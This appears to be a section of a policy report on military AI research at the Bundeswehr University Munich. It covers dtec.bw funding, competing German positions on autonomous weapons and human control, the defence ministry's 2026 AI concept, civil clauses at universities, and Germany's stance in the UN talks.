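dtec.bw presents itself as more military than it did in 2020. It organised the closing conference around cyber, space, air, sea, land and people, and scheduled a panel on innovation for defence. An officer from the Bundeswehr's planning office and a Munich professor were to present a simulation project for the medical service. In February, Enforce Tac's *Introduction to the session* advertised four dtec.bw "success stories" and a discussion with military partners at a security trade fair. Some of this is probably a change of label, since SPARTA was on the conference programme under the same headings as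 the military projects.

The agreement with the planning office in November 2026 is stronger evidence of change. Major General Stefan Lüth, who heads the office, said that solutions from earlier joint projects went directly into the capabilities of the armed forces. He has an interest in saying so, but the data collector is an actual device for military vehicles, and it largely answers the criticism that the university neglected military driving. It is weaker evidence about MORE, because CPM Defence Network does not link the device to that project or to dtec.bw money.

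### Funding after dtec.bw

The programme ran until 2026, as the Council had recommended, though it is unclear whether the ministry also reduced the funding gradually. For the period from 2027, the Council had asked the ministry to set clear aims first and then choose the best form of funding. The conference programme mentions no successor, and there appears to be no public announcement of one. The agreement with the planning office is not an obvious replacement, because the office offers internships, thesis topics and teaching, but the announcement of the agreement mentions no research budget.

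Start-ups have another route in the Palladion Defence Accelerator, which took part in the closing conference. The accelerator does not address Munich's most pressing problem, the upkeep of its laboratories. Munich told the Council that it could not keep its dtec.bw equipment running from its ordinary budget because of the cost of maintenance, repairs and specialist staff, while Hamburg said that it could keep its own running that way. The stimulus money could not pay for permanent posts, and most of the people it brought to Neubiberg were doctoral researchers on temporary contracts.

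## Positions on how far and how fast the Bundeswehr should adopt AI

Researchers in Neubiberg disagree about how the Bundeswehr should use AI. Three want it to adopt the technology much faster. The political scientist Frank Sauer has argued for more than a decade that autonomous weapons need rules. The defence ministry's position lies between these two positions, and outside critics object to military research at universities in general.

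### The case for moving faster

*Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* argues that the Bundeswehr needs AI to deter an attack effectively and to fight a modern war if deterrence fails. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats, published the paper in March 2026. Three of its four authors, Natascha Zowislo-Grünewald, Franz Beitzinger and Dierk Spreen, work at the university's Institute for Organisational Communication, where Zowislo-Grünewald is a professor. The fourth, Ferdinand Gehringer, is a lawyer at a consulting firm. The paper grew out of a workshop with the Estonian Military Academy that brought together 53 people from research, business, government and the armed forces.

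The paper's motto is "no AI without practical value, but also no restriction of its potential". It identifies gaps at every stage of a battle. According to the paper, the Bundeswehr struggles to spot small drones at low altitude, takes too long to turn data into decisions and pays too much to shoot down cheap drones. It also argues that new ideas spend years in a "valley of death" between concept and use. It attributes these problems as much to attitudes as to equipment, because leaders are overcautious and tolerate few mistakes. It recommends that the ministry award some contracts directly and use the leeway the law already gives it instead of holding itself to stricter standards.

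For weapons, they propose that one operator direct many drones. Within a fixed zone, which they call an engagement box, the drones would decide and act on their own, though a person could still step in. This would make the drones faster and harder to jam. The proposal also includes an ethics board, teams that try to break the systems, and records that let reviewers trace each decision. Developers, operators and users would be liable for errors.

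The paper's complaint about slow adoption fits the Science Council's finding that the Bundeswehr made too little use of MissionLab, a facility at its own university. The paper is weaker on how much AI would help. Its notes explain terms but cite no studies, and it does not estimate how much time or money its proposals would save.

### Sauer's case for binding rules

Sauer is head of research at the university's Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight, according to the institute's profile, *PD Dr. Frank Sauer*. The ICRC's profile, *Frank Sauer*, lists him as an expert on the commission for the responsible use of technology in the Future Combat Air System and as a leading member of a group that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

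In *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces*, Sauer (2018) named logistics, maintenance and the early detection of crises as areas where AI could help the Bundeswehr. He does not oppose military AI as such, but he considered autonomy in weapons much more sensitive, especially when a weapon can find and attack targets without human control.

In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen* (2023), Sauer complained that Germany had no official document on weapon autonomy comparable to those of its partners. He thought this made it harder to answer the public's partly well-founded concerns and to agree on standards with allies. In his view, it also delayed the development, testing and purchase of new systems and weakened Germany's influence at the United Nations.

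This argument should also appeal to people who want faster adoption, since engineers cannot build a weapon to a standard that nobody has written. In *AI in the military*, Nana Brink and Wilhelmine Stenglin of Table.Media reported that the Bundeswehr still lacked an AI strategy when it approved the purchase of loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

Sauer's views appear to have shifted. In a 2016 article, he called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In July 2026, he and Vanessa Vohs welcomed new rules on weapon autonomy under the headline "Bye bye, human in the loop". A human is "in the loop" when a system needs a person's approval for each action. The headline suggests that Sauer no longer considers approval of every strike the only acceptable form of control, if he ever did.

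### The official line

The Bundeswehr's public position, set out in *Ethische Standards für KI in der Bundeswehr* (2026), is that people should continue to make the important decisions, with AI systems supporting them. In *Verantwortungsvoller Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, the member of parliament Markus Grübel and his co-author Müller argue that the Bundeswehr cannot shut itself off from AI but must use it in line with the values of the constitution.

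The defence ministry (BMVg) put its concept *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) into force on 9 April. It wants its staff to weigh the risks of using AI against the risks of not using it, which include falling behind an enemy and losing capabilities for lack of personnel. The ministry also wants the rules to make responsible use possible without substantially restricting or delaying it.

The concept also contains safeguards. Experts who did not help develop a system must validate it, and high-risk systems must pass a set of tests without a single failure. In critical areas, personnel must keep practising without AI so that they can still work if an enemy disables it.

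The concept is more permissive about weapons than the public slogan. The ministry writes that human control "is not to be equated with human interaction". A person should take part in choosing and attacking targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires it. Combat in the air or at sea, far from civilians, may require less human involvement than combat in a city. The important human decision may therefore come before the mission, when a commander decides where a weapon may operate and what it may attack.

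Two passages weaken the safeguards. The ministry wants to keep reviewing its ethical principles and adapt them if necessary, taking into account that values can change in a crisis or war. This could loosen the limits when they matter most. The ministry also wants to name a responsible "person or system component" for every decision, but a component cannot be held responsible for a death, and the ministry says elsewhere that people must bear responsibility for using autonomous weapons.

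The university helps prepare policy in this area. At the ministry's request, the two Bundeswehr universities produced *KI-Souveränität der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026), a study of how independent Germany is in AI for defence. The ministry also contributed to the study, which makes it closer to joint staff work than an outside assessment.

The official position is probably the closest to public opinion. In *Die Einschläge kommen näher*, Masuhr and Schaal (2026) found general support for Germany having its own military AI, but only under certain conditions. They describe a tension between protecting soldiers and keeping people in control, which is also the hardest trade-off in the ministry's concept.

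### Opposition to military research at universities

CODE drew criticism well before its expansion. In June 2016, *The Wars of the Near Future (IV)*, an article on the news site german-foreign-policy.com, described CODE's annual conference as a cyberwarfare meeting attended by ministries and arms companies. The article linked CODE's work to the Bundeswehr's plans for attacks on enemy computer networks.

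It shows clearly that CODE was close to the military and the arms industry, but its evidence that CODE was preparing attacks is weaker. The research it lists includes detecting intruders, identifying malware, building computers that protect themselves and analysing weaknesses. Attackers could also use the analysis of weaknesses, the same difficulty as with SynData and ADRIAN.

Other critics reject the idea that research is neutral until somebody decides how to use it. Bächle and Bareis titled a 2025 essay "AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent", as listed in Universität Bonn's *Forschung*, and they write in the subtitle that AI erases the line between civilian and military life. If they are right, classifying projects as civilian or military achieves little.

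Many opponents of military research favour a civil clause (Zivilklausel), which commits a university to research for civilian purposes only. Supporters see such a clause as academic self-government, because the members of a university decide together what its work should serve. Critics of the clause reply that the majority then restricts the freedom of a colleague who wants to work on defence. Both sides can appeal to academic freedom, whether the institution's or the individual researcher's.

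Bavaria sided with the opponents of civil clauses in July 2024, when its parliament passed a law to promote the Bundeswehr that forbids universities to restrict their research to civilian uses. The Bavarian branch of the education union GEW and other critics of the law challenged it before the state's constitutional court in 2025. The law has little effect on research in Neubiberg, since a university run by the defence ministry was never likely to adopt a civil clause. Civilian universities in Bavaria are more affected, because their members can no longer use such a clause to keep their institution out of joint military projects.

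### Human approval at machine speed

Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each drone proposes one target a minute. The operator then has three seconds for each decision, with no time to check a second camera or ask anybody. The operator formally approves every strike, but can do little more than trust the software or reject everything.

Two accidents show how people fail under this kind of pressure. During the Iraq war in 2003, the computer of a US air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and shot the jet down. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

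People trusted a machine that was wrong in the first case and misread one that was right in the second. Keeping a human in the loop therefore does not rule out error, but neither accident shows that a machine acting alone would have done better.

Sauer has long worried about speed. In an interview with International Reports, a journal of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, he warned that people could lose control of systems that act at machine speed. In a question published by the Deutscher Bundestag, members of parliament described drone swarms that people can no longer significantly control as a foreseeable development, and asked whether Germany's defences against them would suffer.

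The ministry's answer is to exercise control earlier. Under criteria that Germany shares with France, people must understand how a weapon works, test its reliability and set precise limits on each mission's aim, target types, duration and area. They must also keep the weapon within a responsible chain of command. This is probably the more realistic form of control for very fast systems, because an officer may have hours to set such limits but only seconds to approve a strike.

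This approach also has a weakness, because the situation can change after launch. A field that was empty when the officer drew the zone may be full of refugees an hour later, and the chance to intervene helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. The larger the zone and the longer the mission, the less the officer's decision controls what happens. The engagement box that Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues propose is looser than the ministry's criteria, since, as far as they describe it, it fixes the zone but not the duration or the types of target.

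Responsibility is also harder to assign when many people shape a weapon's behaviour. In *GIGA Focus Global*, the Hamburg research institute GIGA warns that commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers may each understand too little of a system for a court to hold any of them responsible. It adds that a legal review before use is of little use if the weapon keeps learning afterwards. The ministry's concept partly addresses this by separating development from operation and requiring a new validation after retraining. But it also allows updates during missions and calls for weapons to adapt frequently, which will put pressure on the people doing the checks.

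CODE's 2025 workshop "AI and Leadership" dealt with a milder version of the same problem, concerning management decisions rather than weapons. According to RI CODE, the participants concluded that an organisation must define roles, approval steps and liability if people are to stay in the loop. They also proposed a "living lab" to study how people and AI make decisions together. These conclusions came from a discussion, not an experiment, but they give a useful minimum for weapons too. Somebody must know who set the limits, who can stop the system and who answers for a mistake.

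An experiment could show how short decision times can get before human approval no longer gives real control. Researchers would give trained operators a stream of proposed targets, some of them deliberately wrong, and gradually shorten the time for each decision. If the operators reject most of the wrong targets when they have 30 seconds but hardly any when they have three, approval at the faster pace is a formality. MissionLab's simulators would suit this test. A second test would need to measure how often a weapon leaves its limits, or stays within them but attacks the wrong thing because the scene has changed.

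### Restraint and deterrence

The ministry expects that enemies may hand over more and more decisions to machines, which would make the battlefield faster and deadlier for German soldiers. Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues see this as a reason to adopt AI quickly. In *Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, however, Hansen and Sauer (2019) examined the spread of the technology, new vulnerabilities and the danger of escalation, and concluded that the American strategy on weapon autonomy would not improve US security in the medium and long term.

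The two arguments cover different periods. A country can gain an advantage from a new weapon this year and still be worse off in ten years, once its rivals have copied the weapon. Hansen and Sauer also wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and their subject was a superpower that could hope to lead the field. Germany is in a different position, because its restraint alone would not stop Russia from using such weapons.

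How much restraint weakens deterrence depends on the rule. If a person must approve every strike, a drone cannot attack once the enemy jams its radio link, but it can carry on if people set the target types, area and duration beforehand. The ministry's criteria therefore probably weaken deterrence only slightly, while a strict approval rule could weaken it considerably. Neither rule applies to AI for maintenance or logistics, which Sauer also supports.

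Field trials could measure part of this. The Bundeswehr could run the same mission under heavy jamming with each rule and compare the numbers of targets hit, mistakes and losses. Wargames, a subject the university shares with the Bundeswehr's planning office, could test whether fast weapons on both sides make a crisis escalate. But no trial in Germany can measure what an enemy's leaders believe, which deterrence also depends on.

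### Whether defence research can stay apart from weapons

In October 2020, the left-wing party Die Linke asked the German government what dtec.bw was for. The government replied in *Das neue Zentrum für Digitalisierungs- und Technologieforschung der Bundeswehr* (Bundesregierung, 2020) that dtec.bw itself would finance no armament projects. It also answered "no", without elaborating, when asked whether dtec.bw would support research into offensive military uses of new technology, including AI.

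The first statement is true in a narrow sense. The government defined armament projects as those funded from two particular chapters of the defence budget, and listed purchases such as ammunition, trucks and helicopters. The money for dtec.bw came from a different chapter, so by that definition it could not have financed an armament project, whatever dtec.bw's researchers did.

The government replied on 29 October, two days after the Munich senate had voted on its open round. The selection was not finished, so the reply was partly a forecast. It described three of the AI projects chosen by then, which were to manage supply chains, automate production and help ships identify people and objects in the water. All three sound civilian, or at least peaceful.

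Later projects fit the second statement less well. GhostPlay, the Hamburg project on defence against drone swarms, is military but defensive. MissionLab is harder to classify. Its researchers study how a pilot can direct uncrewed aircraft, and an air force could use the same methods to protect its own airspace or to find and attack enemy air defences. MissionLab has not produced a weapon, but whether its research is offensive or defensive depends on a mission that somebody else will choose.

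The EU's AI Act also distinguishes systems by purpose, exempting those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In January 2025, the defence ministry's lawyers concluded that the duties of companies making dual-use products would probably not bind the armed forces once they used those products for a genuinely military task. A program covered by the Act in a hospital can therefore be exempt on a battlefield. The lawyers also warned that European courts interpret such exemptions narrowly.

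Research can therefore be kept separate from buying weapons, but much less easily from developing them. If software from MissionLab or GhostPlay ended up in a weapon the Bundeswehr uses, the government's assurance would have been correct about the budget but misleading about the result. In 2020 the government had no plans to publish documents on its funding decisions, and it could not yet say whether the Bundeswehr would get exclusive rights to any results. Publishing those decisions now, along with the contracts and licences, would let outsiders check how separate the research is from weapons development.

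### Germany's position in the UN talks

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In late 2023, its member states asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

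In April, the BMVg set out Germany's position that all parties to the convention should commit to measures that ensure human control. These measures, which Germany shares with France, range from training and testing to precise limits for each mission. The ministry also says that Germany supports efforts to regulate or outlaw lethal autonomous weapons, but it does not say in the concept whether the commitments should be made in a treaty.

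The ministry defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that is designed primarily to use deadly force against people alone and that can perceive its surroundings, decide, act and learn without any human influence or control. This excludes a drone that attacks tanks, even if it kills their crews, and any weapon that cannot learn. Germany could therefore support a ban on weapons that meet this definition and still buy most of the autonomous systems its armed forces are likely to want.

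GIGA goes further and calls for binding prohibitions on unpredictable autonomous weapons, with technical standards for human control. It considers voluntary measures, such as the US political declaration on military AI, clearly insufficient. The ministry lists the same declaration among the initiatives Germany has contributed to. The wording German diplomats propose in the talks would show how far they want regulation to go, above all whether they accept binding rules for weapons that attack vehicles and buildings as well as people.
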